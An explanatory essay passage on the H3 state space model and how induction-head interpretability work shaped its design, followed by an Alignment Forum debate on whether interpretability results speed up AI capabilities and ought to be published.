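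H3 is a state space model, a design that keeps a running memory of the text and updates it with each token. The computation it needs grows nearly in proportion to the text's length, while attention's grows with the square of the length. But earlier state space models were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used a test from the work on induction heads. In this test, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the text. A two-layer attention model scored 100 percent, while two existing state space models scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent. Guessing would score 5 percent.

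They then designed a layer that could pass:

output = Q · M_long(M_shift(K) · V)

Q, K and V have roughly the same roles as in attention, and each multiplication is element by element. M_shift is a short memory that makes the previous token's key available at the current position. Multiplying by V ensures that the current token enters the long memory, M_long, only if the previous token was the right key. The final multiplication by Q retrieves what is stored when that key appears again. M_shift provides, without attention, the same one-token shift that a previous-token head provides for an induction head.

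H3 scored 100 percent on the induction test and did much better than older state space models on real text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later co-wrote the paper on Mamba, a better-known state space model. That paper also used an induction test.

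Interpretability did help capabilities here, but the results suggest that the help was modest. One of the older designs, which had failed the induction test almost completely, reached 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers as well. So the hybrid could have had nearly all of its advantage over the transformer without the new layer.

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, an Alignment Forum discussion prompted partly by such worries, found that the field had produced very few capability gains and that most advances had come from trial and error and general insights. It warned that this might only show how little interpretability had achieved so far, since tools good enough to make models safer would probably also help make them more capable. One contributor thought that proper alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one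 as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such insight could lead to massive improvements in capability.

The contributors disagreed about what to do. Soares would have liked a large community that shares its results internally and promises not to use them for capabilities. Nanda worried about direct effects, citing induction heads as an example, but opposed secrecy because he thought getting good at interpretability was crucial and the field was still bad at it. Stephen Casper pointed out that many interpretability tools make models perform worse.

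Nanda's position seems stronger for work before 2022. Finding induction heads two years earlier would not have brought H3 forward by two years, because most of the state space models it improved on did not exist in 2019. Secrecy would have done definite harm, because Lieberum's check of GPT-2, Redwood's replication and the indirect object circuit all came from people outside Anthropic who had read its published work.
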